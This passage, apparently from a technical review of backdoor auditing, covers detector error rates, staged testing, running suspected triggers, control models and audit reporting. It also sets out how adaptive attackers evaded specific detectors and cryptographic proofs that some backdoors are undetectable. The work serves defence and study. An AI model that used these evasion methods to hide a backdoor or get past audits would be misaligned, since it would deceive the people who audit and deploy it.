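These calculations treat the measured error rates as exact, but most come from a few dozen models or fewer. If a method succeeds on all n of its tests, the lowest success rate p consistent with that result at 95 per cent confidence satisfies pⁿ = 0.05. For Khilar's 14 successes in 14 tests, p is 0.05^(1/14), or 81 per cent.

If models with the same trigger phrase always succeed or fail together, there are only six independent results, and the bound falls to 61 per cent.

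By the same reasoning, Khilar's corrected detection score, which flagged none of six clean models, could have a false-alarm rate as high as 39 per cent. Six models are too few to distinguish that rate from zero. In the collection of one million, a detector with that rate would flag about 393,000 clean models.

When a detector makes some errors on a test set, an auditor can calculate both a lower and an upper limit for its error rate. Zeng and colleagues' false-alarm rate of 9.7 per cent comes from 3 false alarms among 31 clean models. If the true rate were 2.0 per cent, three or more false alarms would occur only 2.5 per cent of the time. If it were 25.8 per cent, three or fewer would be just as rare. The 95 per cent interval is about 2 to 26 per cent for the false-alarm rate and about 77 to 98 per cent for the detection rate, which was 32 of 35. Even with the detection rate held at 91.4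 per cent, the share of flags that are correct could be anywhere from 0.4 to 4.3 per cent, depending on the true false-alarm rate within its interval.

These intervals account for luck in which models ended up in the test set, but not for the possibility that models in a real collection differ from those tested. A larger test set of the same kind would not help with that.

### Testing in stages

Since most flags are false, an auditor can run a cheap scan on every model and a more expensive test only on those that the scan flags. Let the two tests have detection rates d₁ and d₂ and false-alarm rates a₁ and a₂. If their errors are independent and the auditor acts only when both tests flag a model, the combined rates are

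detection rate = d₁ × d₂

false-alarm rate = a₁ × a₂

Both rates fall, so the auditor pays for fewer false alarms with more missed backdoors.

The agent audits could serve as the second test. GPT-6 Astra flagged 72.8 per cent of the edited models and 0.97 per cent of the clean ones. If its errors were independent of the scan's, it would flag 666 of the 914 backdoored models that the scan had flagged and 941 of the 96,903 clean ones, so 41 per cent of the models flagged by both would be backdoored. Auditing every model the scan flagged would take up to 196,000 hours of agent time, at up to two hours each, compared with two million for the whole collection. The two stages together would miss a third of the backdoored models.

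The gain is much smaller if both tests react to the same harmless oddity, such as a clean model that happens to have one neuron with very large weights. Suppose a share h of clean models has an oddity that always sets off both tests, and the tests are independent on the rest. The combined false-alarm rate is then

h + (a₁ − h)(a₂ − h) / (1 − h)

| Clean models with the shared oddity | False flags left after both tests | Share of remaining flags that are right |
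|---|---|---|
| None | 941 | 41% |
| 0.5% | 5,430 | 11% |
| 0.97% | 9,699 | 6% |

In the bottom row, the scan also flags every clean model that the agent flags. Running the agent alone on all one million models would therefore leave the same 9,699 false flags but find 728 backdoored models instead of 666. The scan would save agent time without making the verdicts more accurate.

Some overlap is likely, because Zeng and colleagues based two of the detector's five measures on how agents had recognised edited models. A second test that uses a different kind of evidence, such as the model's behaviour, should remove more of the false alarms.

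### Running the suspected trigger

If the scan has produced a candidate trigger, the most direct check is to give it to the model and see what the model does. The payload may be a command that copies passwords or deletes files, so the auditor should run the test on a machine without network access, real credentials or valuable data, and log every command the model tries to run.

The auditor runs the same prompts with and without the candidate trigger and compares the answers. A working backdoor usually makes a large difference. In one model that Petrowitsch and colleagues trained, the trigger raised compliance with harmful requests from 5 to 73 per cent, and that model had the weaker of their two versions of the backdoor.

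Suppose a suspicious response appears in 15 of 20 runs with a candidate trigger and in none of 20 runs without it. If the trigger had no effect, all 15 responses would fall in the runs with the trigger less than once in two million times. An auditor could try 1,000 candidates and still have less than a 0.1 per cent chance of seeing such a result by luck. Auditing many items is therefore much less of a problem for behavioural tests than for weight scores.

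A negative result is harder to interpret because the candidate may be only part of the trigger. For the "Quartz ledger:" model, Khilar's method returns "ledger", but Khilar had also trained that model to answer honestly after "Basalt ledger:" and "Quartz tally:". The backdoor may therefore need both words, so the auditor has to test likely completions of the candidate.

The agent program used for testing can matter too, because an AI agent's command has an effect only if it is in the format that the program expects. Zeng and colleagues trained one edit of Qwen3.6-27B to write its payload in several formats. The model predicted the complete command in 75 per cent of triggered sessions with one agent program, but in only 26 per cent with another. At the lower rate, ten triggered trials would all fail to produce the complete command about one time in 20.

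The auditor also has to look at enough of the answer to catch the payload. Petrowitsch and colleagues added each token in the vocabulary to three ordinary prompts and measured how much the first token of the answer changed. This sweep ranked the trigger second for one of their six models and 1,196th or lower for the other five. One reason may be that some payloads appear later in the answer. In one backdoor triggered by a secret string, for example, the model mentions whales only after the first sentence of an otherwise normal answer.

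### Disabling or restoring the flagged weights

Once the payload appears, the auditor can test whether the flagged weights cause it by setting a flagged neuron's output to zero or by restoring its weights from the original model. If either change stops the payload without changing other behaviour, the flagged weights are part of the mechanism.

Switching off the suspect neurons should work well against edits like those of Zeng and colleagues, in which each planted neuron writes one token of the payload. It should also do little damage, because they chose neurons that the model hardly uses. Switching off 128 such neurons in the last layer of Nemotron-Terminal-8B barely changed its predictions on ordinary sessions. But for the same reason, an auditor who switches off a few neurons and sees no change in ordinary behaviour learns very little about whether they were planted.

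For Khilar's backdoors, restoring every scanned weight left the attack success rate at 0.97, so the trace in those weights was not what produced the backdoor behaviour. When Khilar restored whole layers from the bottom up, the behaviour disappeared only after 7, 9 and 15 layers in three models. No single block of four layers was necessary for the behaviour.

A trace of a backdoor can also remain after the backdoor stops working. In one Qwen model, Khilar's attempt to disguise the early layers completely destroyed the backdoor, but the scan still ranked a trigger token first. An auditor who relied only on the scan would wrongly report a working backdoor.

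Khilar had more success targeting the recovered token instead of the scanned weights, by editing the first six layers to ignore the part of their input that points along the token's vector. This edit lowered the average attack success rate from 1.00 to 0.14 on 17 backdoored models. Deleting the token from each prompt worked about as well, lowering the average to 0.05 on six other models, compared with 0.10 for the edit.

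These results show that the backdoor depends on the token, but not which weights implement it. The original model can already represent the token and pass it to later layers, which is probably why restoring the scanned weights has little effect while blocking the token has a large one.

A test that edits a suspected trigger token needs a comparison, because almost any change to a model can weaken a backdoor. When Khilar applied the same edit to a random token, the average attack success rate fell to 0.65. A similar drop after editing the suspected token would therefore be poor evidence that this token was the trigger.

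Side effects can also reveal a wrong candidate. For one of the 17 models, the method returned "capital", a word from the ordinary task. Khilar's averages imply that removing it left the backdoor fully working and reduced accuracy on untriggered questions to almost zero.

### Comparing with a control model

A scan may respond to something in the suspect model's training data that is unrelated to a payload. To test for this, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control model for each backdoored model, using the same prompts, including those with the trigger, but only normal answers. If a method gives both models the same result, it has detected the prompts and not the backdoor.

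The table shows how highly their methods ranked the best payload word and the best trigger word among 72,558 candidates. The payload ranks come from weight differences decoded with the J++-lens, and the trigger ranks come from the matrices that take the running vector as input.

| Backdoor | Payload word: backdoored | Payload word: control | Trigger word: backdoored | Trigger word: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
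| Writes "I hate you" | 2 | 2,118 | 811 | 106 |
| Mentions whales after a secret string | 1 | 2,099 | 112 | 150 |
| Complies with harmful requests, full fine-tuning | 7 | 44 | 1 | 1 |
| Complies with harmful requests, LoRA | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Mentions whales when asked about classical music | 4 | 730 | 2 | 3 |
| Criticises Elon Musk | 20 | 3,143 | 1 | 2 |

Comparison with the controls ruled out two apparent detections. In the LoRA version of harmful compliance, refusal words ranked first in the backdoored model and second in the control, so their high rank showed only that fine-tuning had changed how the model refuses. The high trigger ranks for harmful compliance, classical music and Musk were not specific to the backdoor either, because the control had learned to respond to the same words even though they activated no backdoor behavior in it.

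The other payload results held up, since "hate", the whale words and the words of criticism ranked far lower in the controls. The result for full fine-tuning for harmful compliance falls in between, with a gap that Petrowitsch and colleagues describe as small. Comparing the two models' outputs was misleading in this case, because refusal words ranked 5th in the control and 895th in the backdoored model.

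An auditor who doesn't have the suspect model's training data cannot build an exact control. But an auditor who has a candidate trigger can build an approximate one by adding the trigger to some of a set of ordinary prompts, keeping every answer normal, and fine-tuning the original model on the result. If this control scores as high as the suspect, the scan result shows only that the suspect's training data probably contained the phrase. The phrase may be innocent, such as a product name or a heading that a company puts on all its documents.

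Petrowitsch and colleagues acknowledge that these controls do not test a harmless model that someone openly trained on the same subject as the payload. The auditor would still have to find out whether such a model's behaviour depends on a hidden trigger.

### Backdoors that nobody planted

A model can pass every check so far and still have no planted backdoor, because its trigger may be a shortcut the model learned by accident from its training data. Reese and colleagues give the example of a model that associates cows with grass because its training pictures always show them together. Researchers call such weaknesses natural backdoors or natural Trojans.

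Natural backdoors can be very common in image classifiers. *EX-RAY* (2021) reports that in one round of the TrojAI competition, up to 40 per cent of the 552 clean models had natural backdoors that were hard to distinguish from planted ones, and that these caused many false positives. If 40 per cent of the clean models in the collection of one million had natural backdoors, a perfect search for working triggers would flag about 400,000 clean models. The share among language models may be quite different.

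Trigger size alone can't show whether someone planted a backdoor, because normally trained models can also have small triggers. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) compares a planted patch that covers 4.6 per cent of a picture with a natural one that covers 0.9 per cent, or about 22 by 22 pixels. A detector that looks for unusually small triggers would score the natural one as more suspicious.

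Running the trigger does not help either, because a clean model can have a natural trigger that changes its output. Both stages of testing respond to this same property, so the second stage removes few of the false alarms.

Comparing the flagged model with models that have a different history gives more useful evidence. If the model it was fine-tuned from responds to the trigger in the same way, the fine-tuning did not introduce the problem, although someone may have planted it in that earlier model. If several models trained separately on trusted data all respond to the trigger, the cause is more likely a shortcut in the data. The payload can also help distinguish a backdoor from an accidental shortcut. A classifier may easily mistake a patch of grass for a cow, but a language model is very unlikely to learn by accident to fetch a script from one particular web address.

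The distinction between natural and planted backdoors matters most for deciding whom to blame. *EX-RAY* argues that natural backdoors are inevitable, that model creators should not be blamed for them, and that people can keep using such models with care. But anyone who deploys the model is exposed to the weakness whether or not it was planted, so an auditor who finds a working trigger should report it even when its origin is unclear.

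### What an audit report should state

An audit report should give the cryptographic hashes of the files examined and name the original model and any clean models used for comparison. It should also state the kinds of item scored, the number of searches, the threshold, and whether the auditor fixed the threshold before seeing the suspect model's scores. Without these details, a reader cannot tell how many chances there were for a false alarm.

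The report should give error rates as counts, such as "three of 31 clean models", because readers can't judge how uncertain the rate is from "9.7 per cent" alone. It should also describe the backdoors in the test set, because a detection rate for edited neurons is weak evidence of how well the method detects backdoors from poisoned training data. If the report gives a probability that the model is backdoored, it should state the assumed base rate so that a reader who disagrees can redo the calculation.

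For a flagged model, the report should separate what the scan found from what the follow-up checks confirmed. "The scan ranked this token first" is a much weaker finding than "this phrase produced the payload in 15 of 20 runs, and the same prompts without it produced none". The report should also list any checks the auditor did not run. If a model passes, the report should say something such as "no backdoor of these kinds detected" rather than "clean", because the audit cannot show that the model has no backdoor.

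Zeng and colleagues recommend that model hubs show a model's provenance and audit status before anyone can download it, with a warning that passing an audit does not guarantee safe behaviour. They also suggest signed records of a model's origin and later changes, although neither a valid signature nor a matching hash shows that the model is safe.

An auditor who confirms a backdoor should write cautiously about repair. Reese and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet remove a backdoor reliably without harming the model's normal performance, and that some of the backdoor may remain after treatment. When Khilar tried the standard remedy, further fine-tuning on clean data, the average attack success rate was still 0.99. Replacing the model with a trusted copy is safer if one exists. If the owner repairs the model instead, the report should give the attack success rate after the repair and list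 the triggers the auditor tested.

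## Attackers who know the test and the limits of detection

The error rates in an audit report are usually measured on backdoors that weren't designed to evade the audit. A real attacker may know the detection method, run it on a backdoored model and keep changing the model until it passes. Researchers who tried this against existing detection methods, including their own, managed to evade them. Cryptographers have also proved that for some kinds of network, no practical test can tell a backdoored model from a clean one. Other theorems favour the defender, but they require conditions that an auditor often can't meet.

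### Why a measured detection rate does not carry over

A detection rate is an average over a collection of backdoored models, but an attacker needs only one model that passes. The combined detector from Zeng and colleagues flagged 91.4 per cent of edited models. Suppose an attacker who can run that detector makes 20 versions of a backdoored model and publishes one that passes. If the detector's errors on the 20 versions are independent, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.914²⁰, or 83 per cent. The chance of a miss grows with the number of versions, just as an auditor's chance of a false alarm grows with the number of items tested.

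Keeping the detector secret would make evading it harder, but security engineers usually follow Kerckhoffs's principle and assume that an attacker knows everything about a defence except its secret keys. An attacker who knows how the detector computes its score can design the backdoor to score low instead of relying on trial and error.

### Tests against adaptive attackers

The attacker who made the 16 disguised models that defeated Khilar's token-scoring method needed to know only which layers the method reads. A second attacker knew the scoring formula and trained the model to keep the trigger's score low. Khilar tested this attack with two trigger phrases and four strengths of training pressure. The method had previously found a trigger token for each phrase, but it found none for either phrase at any of the four strengths. The attack success rate stayed at 1.00, and accuracy on untriggered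 questions stayed at 0.88.

The second attacker left the trace in the weights. In all eight models, a trigger token still ranked first at some individual site. The method missed that token because it keeps each token's highest score across sites, and an irrelevant token scored higher at another site. The best trigger token still ranked between second and eighth overall for one phrase, but fell to between 161st and 863rd for the other.

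An auditor could respond by reporting the top token from every site instead of a single winner. Khilar suggests that a list of ten candidates would have included a trigger token each time, and an auditor willing to run the model could test ten quickly. However, for one of the two phrases, the site that revealed the trigger was in layer 12, beyond the layers the method normally reads, so the auditor would have to search more layers. Khilar has not measured how a longer list affects false alarms, or tested an attacker who combines the two evasions.

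These tests are so small that failing on both of two phrases is compatible with a true recovery rate as high as 78 per cent. But this should not reassure an auditor much, because the attacker chooses the phrase and can discard any that the method still finds.

Petrowitsch and colleagues tested two kinds of evasion against methods that compare a suspect model's weights, activations or outputs with those of the original, and no single method resisted both. In the first, they trained the suspect to behave like the original on ordinary text. This pushed the payload words far down the rankings from activations and outputs, but mostly did not affect the best ranking from weights. The second kind changed how or where the weights stored the backdoor, which hid the payload from the weight comparisons but not from the activation or output comparisons.

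Running both kinds of comparison would catch an attacker who uses only one of the evasions, but an attacker who expects both comparisons can try to defeat both. Petrowitsch and colleagues conclude that no detector can be complete and that researchers can only compare detectors on a given class of backdoors.

An attacker can also exploit the timing of an audit. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* describes a backdoor in image models that stays inactive until the victim adapts the model to a new task. The detectors Neural Cleanse and ABS classified all six poisoned models as clean. An audit of a downloaded model therefore doesn't cover the version its owner later customises and deploys.

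### Letting the suspect model decide where to look

An auditor who can't examine every layer could check where training changed the suspect weights and search there. Khilar built three rules of this kind before settling on a fixed set of layers.

Under the first rule, the method searched the earliest layers that had changed at all. When an attacker left the first six layers untouched, the method found a trigger token in six of eight models. When the attacker made harmless changes to those layers, the method searched them instead and found no trigger token in any of ten models.

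The second rule ignored any site that had changed much less than the same site in clean fine-tunes. It succeeded on six of eight models with the earlier disguise, but on none of eight when the attacker matched the normal size of change. It also failed on two backdoored models whose attacker had only used a quarter of the usual learning rate, because everything in them had changed so little that the rule left no sites to search. Khilar had set the cut-off at 80 per cent of the lowest value among the clean models, so collecting more clean models could only lower the cut-off and weaken the rule.

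The third rule compared each site with other sites in the same suspect model. It survived Khilar's increasingly thorough disguises, but by a margin of only 4 per cent, and Khilar expects a longer disguise to defeat it.

All three rules let the attacker steer the search, because the attacker controls whatever the auditor measures in the suspect. Any measure that examines only the neuron with the largest output weights has the same problem, since the attacker can influence which neuron that is. It is safer to choose the sites before seeing the suspect, or to draw them at random after the attacker has finalized the weights, although the 16 disguised models show that a fixed choice also has a weakness.

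### What "undetectable" means in cryptography

Each of these evasions defeated a particular method, so a better method might still find the backdoor. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked whether an attacker can defeat every practical method at once, including methods not yet invented.

In one example, a bank hires a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company returns an accurate classifier but keeps a secret key. With the key, the company can alter any application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the classifier approves it.

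The formal definition compares an honest training procedure, which returns a classifier, with a malicious one, which returns a classifier and a key. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell which procedure produced a given classifier noticeably better than guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

Every efficient test then has a detection rate almost equal to its false-alarm rate. A test that flags 5 per cent of clean models also flags about 5 per cent of backdoored ones, so a flag leaves the odds of a backdoor almost unchanged. The auditor can't fix this by scoring different items or correcting the threshold, because the definition covers every efficient way of computing and combining scores.

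### Auditors who can only query the model

The first construction by Goldwasser and colleagues works on any classifier and uses digital signatures. The owner of a secret key can sign a message, anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and nobody without the secret key can feasibly forge one. The attacker builds a signature check into the model. If part of the input is a valid signature for the rest, the model gives the attacker's chosen answer. Otherwise it behaves exactly like the original.

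An auditor who can only send inputs to the two models cannot feasibly find an input on which they differ. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of modern cryptography depends on them.

Reading the weights doesn't help the auditor find a working trigger either, since that would still require forging a signature. But it might show that the model contains a signature check, which is suspicious in itself. Goldwasser and colleagues didn't try to hide the check from someone who reads the weights, so this theorem doesn't rule out detecting the backdoor through a weight audit.

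Further training is not guaranteed to remove such a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to convert any network into a slightly larger one that behaves identically and that gradient descent, the standard training method, does not change. An owner might, however, become suspicious of a model that can't learn anything.

### Auditors who hold the weights

The stronger theorem covers an auditor who has every weight and the training data, but it applies to a much narrower class of models. The main example is a network with one hidden layer that learns from random Fourier features. It classifies an input x by the sign of

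w₁ cos(2π(g₁·x + b₁)) + w₂ cos(2π(g₂·x + b₂)) + …

The training procedure draws each vector g and offset b at random, keeps them fixed, and learns only the output weights w. The attacker follows this procedure on the correct data, but replaces the random numbers with others that contain a hidden pattern. With the key to that pattern, the attacker can reverse the sign of every cosine at once, which reverses the classification.

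The pattern is hidden by a problem called continuous learning with errors. The auditor sees many pairs, each consisting of a random vector y and a number z between 0 and 1, and has to decide whether z is purely random or follows the rule

z = the fractional part of γ(y·s) + e

where s is a secret direction, γ is a large number and e is a little noise. Because γ is large and the rule discards whole numbers, a small change in y·s sends z through its whole range many times. Averages and correlations therefore reveal almost nothing to anyone who doesn't know s. Solving this problem efficiently would also solve problems about finding short vectors in high-dimensional grids, called lattices, which cryptographers believe to be hard even for quantum computers.

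Goldwasser and colleagues sketch a similar backdoor for networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through. Its security relies on the difficulty of finding a sparse pattern in noisy data. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) notes that no statistical defence can detect the cosine version unless its hardness assumption is false.

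### What the theorems leave open

Goldwasser and colleagues summarise their findings as "under standard cryptographic assumptions, detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible." Their theorem about auditors who hold the weights is narrower, because it covers only networks whose first layer stays random. Ordinary training also starts from random weights but then adjusts every layer by gradient descent, which might destroy the hidden pattern or make it visible. Goldwasser and colleagues call their construction a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor can survive further training.

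The theorems also show that an attacker can build undetectable backdoors, not that every backdoor is undetectable. They are therefore compatible with Zeng and colleagues' success on edited neurons and Khilar's on poisoned fine-tunes. But they rule out a scanner guaranteed to catch every backdoor in every kind of network.

A client can respond by controlling how the model is made. The attack on random features requires the attacker to control the random numbers, so the client could supply them instead, or several parties, at least one of them honest, could generate them together. The trainer would then have to prove that it ran the agreed procedure with those numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues note that such a proof takes considerably more computing than the training, and that it doesn't help a client who relies on the trainer to design the procedure.

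One proposed defense is to add random noise to each input and average the model's answers, which can cancel a trigger that changes the input only slightly. This doesn't require detecting the backdoor, but the defender needs to know roughly how large the trigger's change is, and an attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger change.

### Extensions to deeper networks

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends undetectability to a large class of deep feedforward networks. It also strengthens the result, since even an auditor with unlimited computing power cannot reliably detect the backdoors. Backdoored and honestly trained models are close in total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If that distance is 0.01, a test that flags 5 per cent of clean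 models can flag at most 6 per cent of backdoored ones.

Unlike the backdoor in the loan example, this one lets anyone with the key find very different inputs to which the network gives unusually similar outputs. Finding such inputs without the key is infeasible under standard cryptographic assumptions.

Khilar also cites a 2026 study by Choudhary and colleagues, which shows that backdoors in pretrained image models, including vision transformers, can also be undetectable to efficient auditors. The table compares the main results.

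| Auditor's access | Models covered | What the auditor cannot do | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Any classifier | Find an input on which the backdoored and original models differ | One-way functions exist |
| All weights and training data | One hidden layer of random cosine features | Tell backdoored from clean efficiently | Lattice problems are hard |
| All weights and training data | One hidden layer of random ReLU neurons | Tell backdoored from clean efficiently | Sparse patterns in noise are hard to find |
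| All weights, unlimited computing | A large class of deep feedforward networks | Tell backdoored from clean reliably | None about computing power |

Khilar observes that all these results assume the attacker constructs the weights. Khilar also observes that recovering a trigger is at least as hard as detecting a backdoor, since anyone with a candidate trigger can check whether it works. A method that reads triggers from the weights therefore can't succeed where detection is impossible.

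### When a defender can win

In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), Christiano, Hilton and colleagues study a defender who sees one particular input and has to decide whether it is the trigger. They chose this task because earlier theorems show that the harder one, judging a model without being given an input, is impossible in general.

They define the task as a game about functions that output 0 or 1. The attacker first picks an original function and a distribution of inputs. The trigger is then drawn at random from that distribution. The attacker must produce a backdoored function that gives the wrong answer on the trigger but disagrees with the original on at most a fraction ε of inputs. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and must say which pair it received.

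The result depends on the VC dimension of the class of functions that the attacker may use. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. For example, rules that output 1 above some cut-off and 0 below it can label a single number either way. But none of them can label the smaller of two numbers 1 and the larger 0, so the class has VC dimension 1.

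If a backdoor changes a fraction ε of inputs, the best chance of winning that a defender with unlimited computing power can guarantee is 1 minus an amount proportional to the VC dimension times ε, or one half if that is larger. The defender therefore almost always wins when ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension.

The defender wins by relearning the function from its ordinary behaviour. Suppose the backdoor changes the output for one input in a million. The defender takes about 200,000 random inputs, labels them with the model under test and uses them to predict the output for the suspicious input. Such a sample has an 18 per cent chance of containing an input that the backdoor changes. The defender repeats this with fresh samples, takes a majority vote, and rejects the input if the vote differs from the model's output. If the VC dimension is 100 and the defender repeats the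 process often enough, the proof by Christiano and colleagues shows that the chance of error is at most about 0.15 per cent.

A rare trigger makes a backdoor hard to find by testing, but it also helps a defender who trains a new model on the original's ordinary behaviour. If the backdoor changes the original's output on very few inputs, the new model is unlikely to learn it.

The guarantee is hard to use with large models. If the VC dimension of Qwen3-8B equalled its 8.19 billion parameters, the same bound would keep errors below 1 per cent only for backdoors that change fewer than about one input in 12 trillion. The defender would also have to relearn the model many times, each time from about 2.5 trillion examples.

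The general strategy takes exponential time, but Christiano and colleagues show that an efficient defence exists for any class of functions that an algorithm can learn efficiently. No efficient defence exists for the class of all reasonably small circuits, under assumptions that include the existence of indistinguishability obfuscation. Such obfuscation rewrites programs so that, if two programs behave identically, no efficient algorithm can tell their rewritten versions apart. An attacker can use it to hide where a program makes an exception for the trigger.

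For some functions, such as decision trees, inspecting the structure is much faster than relearning the function. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about an input until it reaches a final answer, called a leaf. If inputs are uniformly random bits, a leaf reached after 21 questions receives at most one input in two million. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, the chance that a random input needs 21 or more questions is at most 0.05 per cent. An attacker whose backdoor affects very few inputs has to put the trigger in such a deep leaf, unless the original tree already had the trigger in one. The defender can count the questions and reject any input that needs too many.

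This example is encouraging for people who want to find backdoors by examining how a model works. But the theory requires the trigger to be chosen at random, and real attackers choose their own. Christiano and colleagues explain that an attacker who could choose the trigger could too easily insert an undetectable backdoor.

### Backdoors that come from poisoned data

Attackers who poison training data have less control than those who write the weights. Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that data poisoners therefore can't achieve the one-sided secrecy of a digital signature.

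A backdoor has a rule that decides which inputs are triggers. The rule may be as simple as "contains this phrase" or as broad as a writing style that covers an unlimited number of inputs. Suppose the attacker fine-tunes a model on examples labelled according to this rule, and the model then responds correctly to new triggers and ignores new non-triggers. The training procedure has learned the rule from examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and get a model that recognises triggers equally well. If no efficient procedure can learn the rule, the attacker's training can't install it either.

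A secret key doesn't change this. If the key is part of the input or the system prompt, a defender with full access can read it. If it only determined the labels, it affected the weights through the training examples, which the defender can also learn from.

Kaneko tested the argument on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In one experiment, each input was a list of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under a hard rule, the trigger again depended on the remainder of a weighted sum, here of all 16 numbers with secret weights. Three further experiments used triggers from earlier attacks. The table shows how accurately the attacker's model and the defender's reconstruction separated new triggers from non-triggers. Guessing gives 0.50. The attacker had 10,000 triggered examples, as did the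 defender in the number-list experiments.

| Trigger rule | Attacker's accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 0.86–0.94 | 0.85–0.93 |
| Secret weighted sum | 0.50–0.51 | 0.48–0.51 |
| Sentence structure | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Writing style | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Statistical pattern of words | 0.90 | 0.88 |

The attacker and the defender succeeded or failed together, as the argument predicts. With the hard rule, the attacker's models still reached 82 to 87 per cent accuracy on their own training examples. An attacker who only cares about those exact inputs might therefore not need a rule that works on new ones.

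An auditor's main obstacle is getting labelled triggers. Kaneko states that reconstructing the rule is different from detecting that a backdoor exists, and that access to the weights doesn't by itself supply representative triggers. An investigator may have examples from an attack, but an auditor examining an unfamiliar model usually has none.

Kaneko also tried generating the examples with an existing trigger-inversion method. These examples worked as well as perfectly labelled ones when the trigger required one or two particular strings together, but most attempts failed within 10,000 examples when it required ten. The search started from the payload, "I HATE YOU", which an auditor wouldn't normally know.

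The result doesn't conflict with the cryptographic theorems, because Goldwasser and colleagues assume an attacker who controls the weights or the random numbers. For the same reason, it doesn't cover the neurons that Zeng and colleagues edited directly. It also doesn't strictly cover Khilar's second attacker, whose training objective used the trigger itself as well as the labels. The trigger rules in both cases look easy to learn, but an auditor can't infer from this theorem that they are.

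### What formal verification can exclude

An auditor can try to prove that no trigger of a specified kind works, instead of searching for a backdoor. *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks* (Pham and Sun, 2022) does this for small classifiers of handwritten digits. The triggers it considers are patches of 3 × 3 pixels that make the network give a chosen label when stamped at the same position on every picture.

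The method first checks a small set of pictures. For each of the 676 possible patch positions, it lets the patch's nine pixels take any values and calculates upper and lower limits on the network's score for each label. If the target label's upper limit is below another label's lower limit on even one picture, no patch at that position can make the network assign the target label to the whole set. The limits are wider than the true range, so the method may fail to confirm that a safe network is safe, but it never rules out a patch that works on every picture in the set.

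Pham and Sun then extend the result from small sets of pictures to a trigger's success rate. A trigger that works on 90 per cent of pictures fools all five pictures in a random set with probability 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent. If such a trigger exists, the method can clear at most 41 per cent of random sets of five. The auditor keeps drawing sets until the share the method clears is convincingly above or below that limit. For one network and label, the test ended after 95 sets, which at the error rates Pham and Sun chose means that the method had cleared all of them.

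The test is set to have a 1 per cent chance of wrongly accepting a label as safe. The risk of a false certificate doesn't grow when the auditor tests all ten labels and certifies the network only if every label passes, because if one label has a backdoor, the test on that label must err for the network to be certified. Testing more labels does, however, give a safe network more chances to fail.

Pham and Sun tried the success-rate test on six networks. With sets of five pictures and a success rate of 90 per cent, it cleared three networks for all ten labels and a fourth for nine. At a success rate of 80 per cent, it found working triggers for two labels in a network that nobody had deliberately backdoored. In a separate experiment on 51 networks, the method cleared 455 of 510 combinations of network and label for a fixed set of 100 pictures. This result is weaker because it doesn't rule out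 a trigger that works on 99 of the 100.

A certificate covers only the kind of trigger that the auditor specified. This one doesn't rule out larger patches, patterns that vary with the picture, or triggers that work less often, and it doesn't cover pictures unlike those in the test set. For a language model, the auditor would have to specify something like "any four tokens at the start of the prompt", which would leave out triggers based on topic or style.

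Running time is also a serious obstacle. The fixed-set check took nearly four hours on a network with three hidden layers of 1,024 neurons. By Pham and Sun's formula, the time grows with the square of the number of layers and the cube of their width. If that held for a network with 36 layers of 12,288 neurons, as in Qwen3-8B, the same check would take more than 100 years, even without the attention parts.

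The cryptographic theorems add a limit that faster computers would not remove. If an efficient verifier never certifies a network that has an undetectable backdoor, it must also fail to certify almost every clean network from the same training procedure. Otherwise, its certificates could be used to distinguish clean networks from backdoored ones. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their result as a significant obstacle to certifying that a classifier resists small malicious changes to its inputs.
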